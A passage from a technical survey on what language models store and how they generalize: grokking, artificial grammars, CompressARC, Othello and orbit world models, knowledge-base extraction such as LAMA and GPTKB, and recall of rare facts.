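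But networks trained without regularization, meaning anything that discourages complicated solutions, tended to stay in the memorizing phase indefinitely. The pressure towards a shorter description therefore came from the regularization the researchers had added, not from the log-loss. It didn't come from limited capacity either, since the networks had already memorized all their training data. So grokking supports a weaker claim than Hinton's, that a network will replace a memorized list with a rule if its training penalizes complexity.

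*Why Do You Grok?* (2024) explains the delay before generalization without appealing to compression. According to the paper, a network early in training behaves like a kernel method, which can only combine a fixed set of features. The paper proves that, because of the symmetry of modular addition, such a method needs a constant fraction of the whole addition table to learn the task. The network generalizes once it begins to change its features. Changing the scale of the starting weights removed the delay, although the networks then took longer to generalize overall. The rule is equally short whatever the starting weights are, so its length can't explain how long the delay lasts, though it could still explain which solution the network ends up with.

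### What a grammar is worth in bits

Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott (2026), in *Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models*, designed an artificial language in which rules and memory can be told apart by counting bits. It has 60 words in six categories of ten, called A, B, C, D, E and U. A sentence has one word from each of A to E in that order, with a U word either at the beginning or at the end. That makes two million possible sentences, all equally likely, so a model that knows the grammar and nothing else needs

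$$\log_2(2 \times 10^6) = 1 + 6\log_2 10 \approx 20.93 \text{ bits}$$

for each one. One bit says where the U word goes, and each of the six words takes 3.32 bits. A model that knows nothing at all, and gives all 60 words the same probability at every position, needs 35.44 bits. The grammar is therefore worth 14.51 bits per sentence. If a model averages fewer than 20.93 bits on sentences from its training data, it must have memorized something about which sentences they were.

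There are 100,000 ways to choose the words from A to E. Wang and colleagues trained three small transformers on half of these combinations, each with every U word in both positions, and kept 5,000 others for testing. At first, the bits that each network needed for familiar and unseen sentences fell together towards 20.93. The smallest network then stayed there for a million training steps. The middle one slowly dropped below 20.93 on familiar sentences and rose above it on unseen ones, and the largest did the same to a much greater degree.

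Perfectly memorizing the training set saves only one more bit per sentence than the grammar does. The set has a million equally common sentences, so no model can average less than $\log_2 1{,}000{,}000 \approx 19.93$ bits on them. Memorization also gives very long codes to correct sentences outside the set. A list of which combinations are in the training set takes about 100,000 bits, one for each possible combination. The table compares this with the storage each network would have at 3.6 bits per parameter, the figure Morris and colleagues got from random text. The parameter counts are estimates based on the networks' dimensions.

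| Parameters | Storage at 3.6 bits each | How often a familiar sentence took fewer bits than an unseen one, late in training |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 7,000 bits | slightly over 50% |
| 30,000 | 110,000 bits | about 88% |
| 210,000 | 750,000 bits | nearly 100% |

The smallest network had far too little room for the list, the middle one had barely enough, and the largest had plenty. This is the best evidence here for the idea that a lack of room keeps a network to the rules. But all three networks learned the grammar early on, so a shortage of room wasn't necessary for learning it and only stopped the smallest network from going on to memorize the list.

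Wang and colleagues dispute Morris and colleagues' idea that models generalize because they run out of capacity. The two studies disagree less than that suggests, because Morris and colleagues varied the amount of data, while Wang and colleagues followed networks through training on one dataset. Wang and colleagues do refute the idea that memorization must come before generalization.

The order is also the reverse of grokking, probably because this grammar is much easier to find. Each A word appears in about 100,000 training sentences, always right before a B word, so even a simple count of neighbouring words reveals the categories. Such counts don't reveal the rule for modular addition. Wang and colleagues also used no regularization, so nothing in the training discouraged the larger networks from memorizing.

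Wang and colleagues also tested how networks store a category. Words from a category M were always followed by words from N, and words from P by words from Q. Each pair appeared only once, so networks had to use the categories to predict pairs they hadn't seen, which they did. The networks were then given made-up words, represented by points on the line between the centre of the M words and the centre of the P words. After a few hundred training steps, the prediction changed smoothly from N to Q along this line. After very long training, the largest network had replaced the category with information about individual words, so it no longer predicted N at the centre of the M words, though it mostly still did for real M words.

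### Solving a puzzle by compressing it

Liao and Gu (2025), in *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining*, tried to solve François Chollet's ARC puzzles using only compression. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids in which a hidden rule turns the first grid into the second, and the solver must draw the second grid for a new first one. Liao and Gu considered the shortest program that prints all the grids of a puzzle, where the missing grid can be filled in any way. If the rule is to move every object one square to the right, the program needs that rule for the example pairs and can reuse it for the missing grid. Any other drawing would need extra instructions, so the shortest program should print the right answer.

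Searching through all programs would take far too long, so their system, CompressARC, searches only programs of one form. The program turns a block of random numbers $z$ into a probability for each colour in each square, using a network with 76,000 parameters, and then picks the colours. The network starts from random weights and trains only on the puzzle it has to solve, by minimizing

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(N(\mu,\Sigma)\,\|\,N(0,I)\big) + \text{cross-entropy on the known grids}.$$

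The first term is the number of bits needed to specify a useful $z$ instead of a random one. The second is the number of bits needed to correct the colours in the known grids. The sum does not depend on the missing grid, which the network fills in by itself.

In one puzzle, the colour of each box depends on which side of the grid it is on. The numbers in $z$ come in 18 groups, and only four groups still carried information at the end of training. Among other things, these encoded the positions of the lines between the boxes and a table of which colour goes with which direction. A person would write down the rule in much the same way. In some reruns, one of the four groups also lost its information, and CompressARC then usually failed to recover.

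CompressARC solved 20% of the evaluation puzzles and 34.75% of the training puzzles, with two guesses for each. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that CompressARC takes about 20 minutes per puzzle on one ordinary graphics card and won third place among the year's papers. A standard image network trained on the same single puzzle got 0.75%, so it isn't easy to reach 20% this way. But 20% is low compared with other methods. A program that tries rules by brute force, with no neural network and no training data, got 40% on a different set of puzzles, and OpenAI's o3 got 87.5% in 2024. Newer language models do better still.

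Liao and Gu call the result evidence that compression can produce intelligence without pretraining. But a lot of the knowledge is in the network's design, which they built by hand, using the training puzzles to decide what to include. Some of its operations move a pattern by one square or extend it in a straight line. The network can extend patterns over short distances but not long ones, which suggests that it solves the puzzles its parts suit. The sum it minimizes also treats the length of the weights as a constant. At 16 bits each, the weights would take up 1.2 million bits, while eight of the largest grids take only about 24,000 bits to write out, so the whole program is much longer than the puzzle. Liao and Gu can partly answer this, because the network treats all colours and directions alike. The weights can't single out red or left, so that information has to come from $z$, where it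 adds to the sum.

### A board that nobody showed the network

The best-known evidence that prediction can produce a model of the world comes from the board game Othello. In 2022, Kenneth Li and others trained a network on lists of Othello moves without showing it a board or telling it the rules. They then trained classifiers that could read the state of each square from the network's activations. When they altered those activations to represent a different board, the network's predicted moves changed to match. Tracking the board helps compress Othello games because the board is a short summary of all the moves so far and determines which moves are legal next.

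Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, doubt that classifiers can settle the question. If several descriptions of the game can be read from the same activations, a successful classifier doesn't show which one the network relies on. The result also depends on which description the classifier predicts. Nanda and others got different results when their classifiers predicted whether a disc belonged to the player about to move, instead of whether it was black or white.

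Vafa and colleagues tested how the network learns a new task. They randomly assigned a 0 or a 1 to every possible board, trained the network further on a few labelled games, and had it predict the labels of other games. They repeated this with many random labellings. If the network groups games by their boards, it should make the same prediction for two games that reach the same board, and shouldn't consistently do so for games with different boards. The networks instead tended to group games by which moves were legal next, which mixes up different boards that allow the same moves.

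Both Othello results can be true, because the network may use its representation of the board to choose moves but not when it learns a new task. A transformer rereads the whole list of moves at every step, so it never has to store a single summary of the game so far that would be enough to choose every later move.

### Kepler without Newton

Vafa and colleagues ran a similar test with planets. They simulated many solar systems, turned the planets' positions into tokens, and trained a transformer about the size of GPT-2 to predict the next position. It predicted orbits accurately, even in solar systems it hadn't seen. Then they trained it further on a small set of examples that gave the force on a planet at each point in its orbit. If the network had learned Newton's mechanics, it should have learned to predict the forces easily, but its predictions were poor. A program that searches for formulas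 found that the predicted forces followed a nonsensical law of gravity, which changed with the sample of data. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network had learned a collection of shortcuts that each work for one task.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, blame the format of the network's input data. The coordinates were divided into 7,000 bins, each with its own token, and at the start of training the tokens for neighbouring bins are no more related than any other two. Even after 20 billion tokens of training, the network's internal map of space was so distorted that a circular orbit appeared in it as four fuzzy clouds. Gravity depends on distance, which the network can't calculate without a reasonably accurate map. In a simpler test with waves, doubling the number of bins more than doubled the data a network needed to learn an equally good map.

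So Liu and colleagues gave the network plain coordinates and added noise to its training examples to keep small errors from building up. It then learned to fit ellipses to the orbits, as Kepler did. They report that it learned Newton's forces only when they also restricted it to the last few positions, which kept it from fitting a curve to the whole path. Under Newton's laws, the current and previous positions are enough to calculate the next one if the time steps are short.

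This shows that transformers can learn Newton's law from orbits, so Vafa and colleagues' negative result isn't a general limit. But the transformer was pushed towards the law by a restriction that people chose because they already knew it. Better compression of the data would not have been enough. Kepler's description of an orbit in a plane takes five numbers: the size, shape and orientation of the ellipse, the starting point on it, and the time a full orbit takes. Newton's also takes five, two for the starting position, two for the velocity and one for the strength of the sun's pull. Vafa and colleagues left out the planets' pull on one another because it is tiny, and without it Kepler's ellipses are exact. A network that uses Newton's law would therefore predict these orbits no better than one that uses only the ellipses, and would save no bits.

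The two networks would have the same log-loss, like the model that memorized a page of sums and the one that could add. They would give different answers when asked for something the data never tested, such as a force. Limited data can always be extrapolated in more than one way, so every learning method has to favour some possibilities over others. Researchers call this preference its inductive bias. An Occam bound doesn't help here because it covers only new examples of the same task. Vafa and colleagues found that the difference matters in practice, because networks that did better on their test also did better when trained on new tasks that depend on the underlying rules.

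A network that has learned only elliptical orbits could predict an eclipse that no table lists, but not what would happen if a passing star pulled on the earth, so whether it has a model of the world depends on what you need it to predict. Richer data would favor Newton's law. For example, Neptune's pull shifts Uranus away from the ellipse that Kepler's laws give it, and Newton's law would take fewer bits than a list of corrections. Unlike these networks, a language model is also trained on physics textbooks that state Newton's law, but GPT-3's trouble with addition shows that a model can't always apply a rule its corpus explains.

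## Querying released models as knowledge bases

Researchers can check what a small network learned about planets or invented people because they made the training data themselves. With a released model, they usually have to ask it questions and compare its answers with a knowledge base, a database of explicit facts. Wikidata, a large public knowledge base, stores facts as triples of subject, relation and object, such as (Dante, born in, Florence). In 2019, researchers at Facebook and University College London asked whether a language model could itself serve as a knowledge base.

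### Filling in the blank

Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019), in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, turned subject-relation-object triples into sentences with a gap at the end. The triple for Dante's birthplace became "Dante was born in ___", and a model counted as knowing the fact if it ranked "Florence" above the roughly 21,000 other words on a fixed list. Their test, LAMA, has 34,039 Wikidata facts covering 41 relations in its largest part.

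The best model was BERT-large, a 340-million-parameter network that Google had trained to restore hidden words in Wikipedia and books. It got no further training for the test. Its main competitor was a relation extractor, a program built to find triples in sentences. Petroni and colleagues gave the extractor the Wikipedia sentences that state the test facts. They also let it get credit for finding the right relation in a sentence even when it had picked out the wrong names.

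| Facts | Always giving the commonest answers | Relation extractor | BERT-large |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-to-one (capital of) | 1.8% | 10.0% | 74.5% |
| Many-to-one (native language) | 23.9% | 33.8% | 34.2% |
| Many-to-many (shares a border with) | 22.0% | 36.7% | 24.3% |
| All 41 relations | 22.0% | 33.8% | 32.3% |

BERT nearly matched the extractor overall, and Petroni and colleagues suggested that language models "might become a viable alternative" to knowledge bases extracted from text. But on many-to-many relations, BERT barely beat a program that ignores the subject of the question and always gives the most common answers.

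The next year, Adam Roberts and others at Google replaced the fill-in-the-blank prompts with ordinary questions. In *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters* (2020), they fine-tuned models of up to 11 billion parameters to answer these questions with no text to consult, a task they called closed-book question answering. They described the model as having to "look up information" in its parameters. *Knowledge Prompts* (2022) lists two scores for the largest model on the quiz questions of TriviaQA, 51.0 and 60.5, after extra training on the names in Wikipedia. *Can Generative Pre-trained Language Models Serve as Knowledge Bases for Closed-book QA?* (2021) reports less encouraging results for Facebook's model BART, which had trouble remembering details and also had trouble answering questions about those it had remembered.

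### Educated guesses

Other researchers soon found that the models often answered without retrieving a stored fact. In 2020, Nora Kassner and Hinrich Schütze added "not" to the test sentences. Models tended to complete "Birds can ___" and "Birds cannot ___" with the same word, "fly". An irrelevant word in front of the sentence could also change the answer, so "Talk? Birds can ___" might produce "talk".

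In 2021, Yanai Elazar and others reworded the sentences without changing their meaning, and the models often changed their answers. The same year, Boxi Cao and others built a version of the test in which every answer was equally common. The models gave much the same mix of answers as before, so their scores fell. The models seemed to give answers typical of the question, such as a big city after "was born in".

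In the examples that Petroni and colleagues published, BERT's top five guesses for the birthplace of the composer Francesco Bartolomeo Conti were Rome, Florence, Naples, Milan and Bologna. Florence is right, but anyone who recognized the name as Italian could have made the same list. For "Hamburg Airport is named after ___", BERT ranked Hess, Hermann and Schmidt above Hamburg.

Petroni and colleagues had anticipated part of this criticism. They argued that because wording mattered, their scores were a lower bound on the knowledge stored in a model. *How to Query Language Models?* (2021) supports this argument, because adding a few worked examples to the prompt improved the scores drastically. Cao and others replied that such examples help mostly by showing the model what type of answer to give.

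BERT is tiny by today's standards, but newer models are also sensitive to wording. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models, the newest from 2025. They had another model reword each question and filtered out rewordings that changed its meaning. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions chosen to be difficult, GPT-4.1 got 38.3% right in the original wording, 49.2% right in at least one wording, and only 25.0% right in all of them. So for about a third of the questions it originally got right, at least one rewording led to a wrong answer or no answer. Its average accuracy hardly changed, because gains on some questions offset losses on others.

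Two mundane effects could contribute to the gap, though neither seems large enough to explain all of it. More wordings give a model more chances to guess right, and human annotators judged that 2% to 8% of the rewordings they checked, depending on the dataset, did not mean exactly the same thing.

Reasoning before answering helps with some questions. On TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, Qwen3 32B got 44.1% of questions right in every wording when it answered directly and 69.8% when it reasoned first. Reasoning didn't help on SimpleQA, where the figures were 1.6% and 0.8%, probably because it can't recover an obscure fact that the model never stored.

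In *Is This Your Final Answer?*, Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026) tested how stable models' answers were when a harmless sentence was added before the question. Before asking which EP the singer Rosalía released in 2019, for example, they noted that an artist might release an EP in any year of their career. Across 16 models, a randomly chosen right answer on SimpleQA was more stable than a randomly chosen wrong one about 82% of the time. Newer models were more stable on a test of high school statistics. Stability is only a clue that an answer is right, though, since a model can repeat the same mistake every time.

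The results on wording are evidence against a simple version of the copy claim. A wrong answer doesn't prove that training discarded the fact, just as it didn't with Allen-Zhu and Li's invented biographies.

### Writing the facts out

LAMA can only test for facts that its designers already had in a database. *BEAR* (2024), a newer test, has the same limit because it also takes its relations from Wikidata. Simon Razniewski's group in Dresden instead asks a model for everything it can state and saves the answers as a knowledge base. The group starts by asking for triples about one person, the American engineer Vannevar Bush, and then asks about every new name in the model's answers.

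The group's first large run used OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. The table compares two later runs, on GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.1. The GPT-4.1 figures come from *GPTKB v1.5* (2025). The GPT-5.1 figures come from *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale* (Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski, 2026), except for accuracy, which comes from *GPTKB 2.0* (Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski, 2026).

| | GPTKB v1.5 | GPTKB 2.0 |
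|---|---|---|
| Source of the facts | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5.1 |
| Entities | 6.1 million | 1.6 million |
| Facts | 100 million | 38.4 million |
| Entities missing from Wikidata | 57% | 37% |
| Cost of running the models | $14,136 | $6,992 |
| Facts that people judged true | 75% of 100 | 94.5% of 200 |

For comparison, *Auditing a KB Elicitation of Frontier LLM Knowledge* (Ghosh, Giordano and colleagues, 2025) puts Wikidata at 1.62 billion facts and DBpedia, which is extracted automatically from Wikipedia, at 75 million.

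A better model explains only part of the rise from 75% to 94.5%. Version 1.5 identified things by name alone, so facts about Munich the city could be mixed with facts about *Munich* the 2005 film. Version 2.0 gives each entity an identifier and a short description. When Hu and colleagues hid the descriptions from an automatic judge, the share of facts it marked as true fell from 92.8% to 80%, so some of the errors in version 1.5 probably came from confusing things with the same name. Version 2.0 is also much smaller, and the people who built it did the checking.

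GPT-4.1's errors were usually plausible. Ghosh and colleagues collected 50 triples they couldn't confirm, and 32 of them had the wrong object, often one related to the correct object. For instance, the model assigned William McKinley to Ohio's 7th congressional district, when he had represented the 17th.

Version 1.5 has 381,000 relations and 6.1 million entities, so choosing one of each takes at most about 41 bits. If every object were an entity, its hundred million facts would take about 4 billion bits, or 2 billion parameters at the 2 bits per parameter that Allen-Zhu and Li measured. OpenAI hasn't published the size of GPT-4.1, but it is probably far larger. The knowledge base therefore likely contains only a small part of what the model's parameters store, especially since the developers stopped extraction after ten rounds.

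Researchers can use a knowledge base extracted from a model to answer questions about the model that it can't answer itself. When asked whether it knew more men or more women, ChatGPT answered men, but Ghosh and colleagues counted the entries in GPTKB v1.5 and found 1.16 women for every man. The count covers only the roughly 22% of people whose gender the model mentioned.

### What a database guarantees

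Suppose somebody wants all the works of a minor Victorian novelist, and a library database has seven novels by her. The user can rely on the following:

| Guarantee | What the database does |
|---|---|
| Exact lookup | Finds her by an identifier, so a namesake's books stay out |
| Complete listing | Returns all seven novels |
| "Not found" | Returns an empty list when the user asks for her plays |
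| Known source | Shows the reference for each title, if a librarian entered one |
| Local updating | Adds an eighth novel and leaves everything else as it was |
| Consistency | Returns the same titles every time, and returns her name for each title |

These guarantees cover only what is in the database. A novel that the librarian overlooked will be missing from the list, and an empty list of plays doesn't prove that the author wrote none.

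A language model asked the same question has only the tokens of her name, with no identifier to search for. If two novelists share the name, the model may mix up their books unless the prompt distinguishes them. Hu and colleagues could separate Munich from *Munich* because the triple that mentioned the name provided context.

The model also has no stored list with an end. Even if it recalls each title 90% of the time, independently of the others, it produces all seven only 48% of the time. *Foundations of LLM Knowledge Materialization* (Giordano and Razniewski, 2025) measured something similar by repeatedly running the extraction on a narrow topic with the same settings and no randomness. Only 33% of all the names found in two runs about ancient Babylon appeared in both. The overlap was 41% for a television comedy and 51% for the German stock index. Some mismatched names differed only in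 wording, such as "Marduk Temple" and "Temple of Marduk", and allowing close matches raised the overlap to between 58% and 69%. Among names with no Wikidata entry, which might well include a forgotten novelist, the exact overlap on Babylon was only 22%.

Some models never finished listing names for a topic. For Babylon, GPT-4.1-mini stopped after about three hours with 1,670 names, but Llama 4 Scout was still going after four days, with 440,000. Much of Llama 4 Scout's list was invented or off topic, including Iraq's central bank, which opened in 1947.

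A model can reply that it doesn't know, but this reply is a habit learned in training rather than the result of a failed search. In an experiment by Faghih and colleagues, GPT-4.1 answered 39% of SimpleQA questions correctly, got 50% wrong and declined 11%. The much smaller Llama 3.1 8B declined 95%, which spared users many false answers but made it nearly useless as a reference. Asking a model how sure it is doesn't help much either. Wu and colleagues found that models' stated confidence on SimpleQA separated right answers from wrong ones no better than chance. *Do We Know What LLMs Don't Know?* (2025) compared several methods for detecting what a model doesn't know and found that they contradict one another about the same model.

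A model's parameters don't record which document the model learned a title from. The model can write a reference, but it generates the reference the same way it generates the title, so the reference may also be invented. GPTKB 2.0 shows the chain of requests that led to each fact. Its developers call this provenance, but it lets a user trace only the extraction, not the original source.

A model would need further training to learn of a newly discovered novel, though researchers have also tried to edit single facts in the parameters. Ghosh and colleagues could see where GPT-4.1's training data ran out from the dates of deaths in its knowledge base. It has 232 deaths dated 2024, with a steep drop in the second half of the year. OpenAI gives the model's cutoff as 1 June 2024.

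Answers can be inconsistent even when one logically follows from another. If Anna is married to Ben, then Ben is married to Anna, but GPTKB v1.5 contains both statements for only 16% of its marriages. Ghosh and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 directly for 100 of the missing statements. It gave the right spouse 9% of the time, no answer 13% of the time and otherwise a wrong spouse, much as you would expect from the reversal curse.

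### What a database can't do

Petroni and colleagues listed several advantages that language models have over databases. Users can ask questions in ordinary language, and nobody has to draw up a schema, which is the list of relations that a database recognizes. In their example, a database with a relation called "works-for" returns nothing to somebody who asks for "is-working-for". A reader who remembers only the plot of a Victorian novel can describe it to a language model, but a library database can help only if it includes plots.

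Models also contain information that Wikidata's editors have left out. More than a third of the entities in GPTKB 2.0 have no Wikidata entry, but Hu and colleagues could verify 96% of a sample of its entities, so most of those missing from Wikidata are probably real. Common relations in GPTKB v1.5 include "notable for" and "notable work", which record why people care about something. Wikidata is weighted towards things that are easy to catalogue, and scholarly articles make up 38% of it.

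The guessing that Cao and others criticized can also be useful. If Wikidata had no birthplace for Conti, it would return nothing, while BERT's list narrows the search to five Italian cities. This is a soft inference, a probable conclusion drawn from similar cases. It would be a good answer if it were labelled as a guess, but a model's guesses and memorized facts can have the same tone.

### Looking things up elsewhere

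A model doesn't have to rely on its parameters alone. In retrieval, a program searches a collection of documents and puts the relevant ones in the prompt. Petroni and colleagues' 2019 comparison included a retrieval system called DrQA, which found Wikipedia articles by matching words and then used a neural network to pick out the answer. On 305 fill-in-the-blank questions, DrQA's first answer was right 37.5% of the time and BERT-large's 17.4%, but DrQA had been trained to answer questions and BERT hadn't. Chatbots with a search tool work similarly, except that the model writes the search terms and can search again if the first results are poor.

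With retrieval, a model still relies on its parameters to produce language, choose search terms and read, but it can get the novelist's seven titles from a catalogue page that it sees word for word. The user can check the page at its address, and a librarian can update it without retraining the model. The model is also better at using facts in the prompt than facts in its parameters, as GPT-3 was in the reversal experiments.

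A model can also query a database directly. The website of GPTKB 2.0 includes a program called GRASP, which takes a question such as "What is Budapest known for?", finds the identifiers for the city and for the relation "notable for", and writes a formal query. The database runs the query and returns every matching entry. If the model chooses the wrong relation, the answer will be wrong, but the user can read the query and see why.

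Retrieval doesn't restore every guarantee. The list of novels will be only as complete as the pages the search found, and the model can misread them or answer from its own memory instead. It may also not search at all, since models don't always use the tools they have, as Gemini 2.5 Pro's errors in long additions showed.

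## Rare facts in released models

Search tools help most with facts that a model hasn't stored in its parameters. If a model is a lossy compressor with limited capacity, it should keep the facts that occur often in its training corpus and drop those that occur rarely. Released models do answer questions about common facts far better than questions about rare ones, but it is harder to show that limited capacity is the reason.

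### What it pays to store

Take the year in which a bridge opened. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, estimates that a founding year takes about 9 bits, because roughly 500 years are plausible. A model that hasn't stored the year needs about 9 bits to encode it every time it comes up in the corpus, and a model that has stored it needs almost none. If the corpus states the year $n$ times, storing it lowers the total loss by

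$$n \log_2 500 \approx 9n \text{ bits}.$$

That is 9 bits for a year that appears once and about 9,000 bits for a year that appears a thousand times, although both take up the same space in the weights.

Suppose a model has room for a million such years, and the corpus contains a million that appear a thousand times each and a billion that appear once. Storing the common years saves 9 billion bits, while storing a million of the rare ones saves 9 million, so the model with the lowest loss stores none of the rare years. With enough room it would store them all, because the pretraining loss doesn't include the space the weights take up. The prediction therefore depends on the model running out of room, as Pan and colleagues' small model did.

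A model can also store a fact roughly. According to *The Cost of Compression* (2026), a model with $B$ bits for $M$ independent facts, each with $K$ possible answers, must get some of them wrong if $B/M < \log_2 K$, even if it saw them all in training. With 6 bits per bridge, a model could either remember two thirds of the opening years exactly and nothing about the rest, or narrow every year down to a range of about eight. Both strategies leave about 3 bits of uncertainty per year on average, so the log-loss is the same. But the first strategy answers at least two thirds of questions correctly, and the second only about one in eight.

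### Counting the documents about Dante

In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) checked the prediction against real training corpora. They used a program to identify names in 2.1 terabytes of text. For each question, they counted the documents that mention both its subject and its answer, such as Dante and Florence for a question about Dante's birthplace. These counts are rough. When they read 300 such documents for TriviaQA questions, 33% contained enough to answer the question and another 27% contained something relevant.

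BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, correctly answered about 25% of the TriviaQA questions that had around ten relevant documents in its training data, and more than 55% of those that had around 10,000. Questions about rare facts don't seem to be harder in themselves, since people given the relevant Wikipedia text did best on them. The fame of the subject doesn't explain the result either. For a question such as where Dante was born, the number of documents that mention only Dante, or only Florence, did not predict accuracy when fewer than five documents mentioned both.

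Kandpal and colleagues then trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model twice. Before the second run, they picked 100 questions from each frequency band and deleted every document relevant to them, about 30% of the corpus. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that originally had many relevant documents and hardly at all on those that had few, which the first model mostly got wrong anyway. So the documents do cause the right answers. The experiment can't show how much each extra document adds, because it removed all of a question's documents at once.

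BLOOM models' accuracy on rare facts improved slowly with size. Kandpal and colleagues extended the trend and estimated that a model would need more than $10^{18}$ parameters to match people on the rare questions (they give $10^{15}$ in their introduction). Even the smaller figure is thousands of times the size of the largest model they tested, so neither is a reliable forecast.

Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022), in *When Not to Trust Language Models*, measured a subject's popularity by its monthly Wikipedia page views instead of by counting documents. They built PopQA, a set of 14,000 questions about subjects of widely varying popularity. On the 4,000 questions about the least popular subjects, a model with 6 billion parameters got 15% right and GPT-3 only 19%. Nearly all the improvement from larger models was on questions about popular subjects. They concluded that larger models reliably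 remember less popular facts than smaller models do, but still not facts far into the long tail.

With one retrieved Wikipedia paragraph in the prompt, a model with 2.7 billion parameters beat unaided GPT-3 on the 4,000 least popular questions in PopQA. Retrieval was less useful for popular subjects. Across all of PopQA, it corrected GPT-3's answer on 17% of questions and turned a right answer into a wrong one on 10%. The retrieved paragraph contained the answer in 88% of the cases it corrected but only 14% of the cases it made wrong. GPT-3 was most accurate, at 46.5%, when a program retrieved text only for subjects below a certain popularity.

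### Knowing and declining to answer

These figures describe the models of 2022. OpenAI released SimpleQA in late 2024 as a harder test, and Li already lists it among the benchmarks on which frontier models are nearing the maximum score. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025) cleaned the set and cut it to 1,000 questions. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro led on both versions, ahead of the more recent GPT-5. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) includes 2,104 questions that were difficult for open models. The answers are all in Wikipedia, so a wrong answer probably doesn't mean that the fact was missing from the corpus.

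Accuracy alone rewards guessing. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, therefore score knowledge and abstention together. Their 6,000 questions cover 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. A model gains for a right answer, loses for a wrong one, and neither gains nor loses for declining. The October 2026 results come from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, run by the benchmarking company where Jackson and colleagues work:

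| Model | Net score (−100 to 100) | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 54 | about 59% | about 5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 46 | 68% | about 22% |

The approximate figures assume that the net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, which fits the company's description. Claude Fable 5.1 gives more right answers than any other model, but it comes third on net score because it also gives many wrong ones. GPT-5.5 had the best accuracy, 57%, on an earlier version of the test from the first half of 2026. The company has since removed the questions that had become too easy, so the rise to 68% probably understates the progress.

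Models that decline to answer more often are safer to consult, but it is harder to find out what they have stored. Li found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 72.6% on his test and its successor, Claude Sonnet 4, only 51.1%. On one group of obscure questions, the older model declined 15% of the time and the newer one 85%. The newer model may well have stored the same facts. Models also omit facts when they do answer. *LLMPEDIA* (2026) had three families of models write about 1.3 million encyclopedia articles from memory and found that omissions were more common than errors.

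### Guessing a model's size from what it knows

If rare facts take up space in a model and can't be worked out from other facts, the number a model can recall should roughly indicate its size. Li tested this with 1,400 questions in seven levels of difficulty, 1,311 of which remained after a check for ambiguity. Many ask for founding years or for the research field of a little-known computer scientist. Across 93 open models, ranging from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, each tenfold increase in size added about 16 percentage points to the score, and size explained 91% of the variation in scores.

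Some large models divide their parameters into groups and use only a few groups for each token. Their total parameter count predicted their scores better than the number of parameters used for each token, as you'd expect if the facts are spread over all the groups.

Li's questions also show that models don't learn every detail about a famous subject equally well. For subjects with articles in at least 16 language editions of Wikipedia, models got the name right 73% of the time and the founding year 47%. For the most obscure subjects, the figures were 30% and 26%. Few of the thousands of pages that name a famous bridge include its opening date.

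This method works much less well for estimating the size of closed models. The first version of the paper put GPT-5.5 at 9.7 trillion parameters. Sturb and LawrenceC reran the analysis in *sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes* and found that the code rounded negative scores up to zero, although the paper said it didn't. They also removed about 9% of the questions as ambiguous or wrong. Their new estimate was about 1.5 trillion, which they didn't trust either. Li replied that he had produced the paper with AI agents in about four days and that the method couldn't yet size closed models reliably. His revised version gives 4.7 trillion, with a 90% range from 1.5 to 15.1 trillion. It also puts Claude Opus 4.8 at 236 billion parameters, compared with 892 billion for Opus 4.5, mainly because the newer model declines more questions.

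The criticism did not overturn the link between model size and recall of rare facts, or the finding that this link has not changed over time. Small models have become much better at reasoning tests since 2023, but Li found no significant improvement in factual recall among models of the same size.

### Limited room or slow learning

A simpler explanation for why models miss rare facts is that each appearance of a fact in training shifts the weights only slightly. A fact that appears once may therefore leave hardly any trace, even if the model has room to store it. This would also make accuracy rise with the number of relevant documents, as Kandpal and colleagues found.

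Experiments with planted facts show that models miss rare facts partly because they see them too few times and partly because they have limited capacity. Allen-Zhu and Li's models stored about half as much when they saw each fact 100 times as when they saw it 1,000 times, even though they had room for more. Pan and colleagues' small model kept failing on its rarest facts however many times it went through the data, so repetition could not make up for its limited capacity.

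In released models, the effect of storage capacity is hard to isolate. The BLOOM models all trained on the same corpus, and the larger ones recalled more facts. This seems to be because they had more room to store them, but larger models may also learn more from each exposure. Li cites a 2024 study by Hoyeon Chang and others, which found that models with 7 billion parameters picked up facts more effectively than models with 1 billion.

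His own result over time is better evidence for limited room. Developers have generally trained newer models of a given size on more text, which should have helped if slow learning were the main obstacle. But he didn't measure how much text each model had seen, and newer corpora may contain a smaller share of obscure facts.

### Stored but not recalled

Both explanations assume that a model that can't answer a question hasn't stored the fact. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested this assumption on 13 models with 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. One of its examples is that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

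One study tested whether a model had stored a fact by giving it the Wikipedia text leading up to the fact, typically about 100 words, and having it either continue the text or answer a question about what came next. The fact counted as stored if more than half of the model's answers were right on either task. It counted as known if the model also passed four questions about it without the passage. Two questions followed the original order ("Where did Oasis first play?") and two reversed it ("Who first played at the Boardwalk?").

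GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95% to 98% of the facts. They failed to recall 26% to 34% of them when they answered without reasoning first, and 11% to 12% when they reasoned. Among Google's open Gemma 3 models, the version with 1 billion parameters had stored 15% of the facts, and the version with 27 billion had stored 77%.

The table shows how Gemini 3 Pro did on facts from the least-viewed fifth and the most-viewed fifth of the Wikipedia pages:

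| | Least-viewed pages | Most-viewed pages |
|---|---|---|
| Facts stored | 94.5% | 99.5% |
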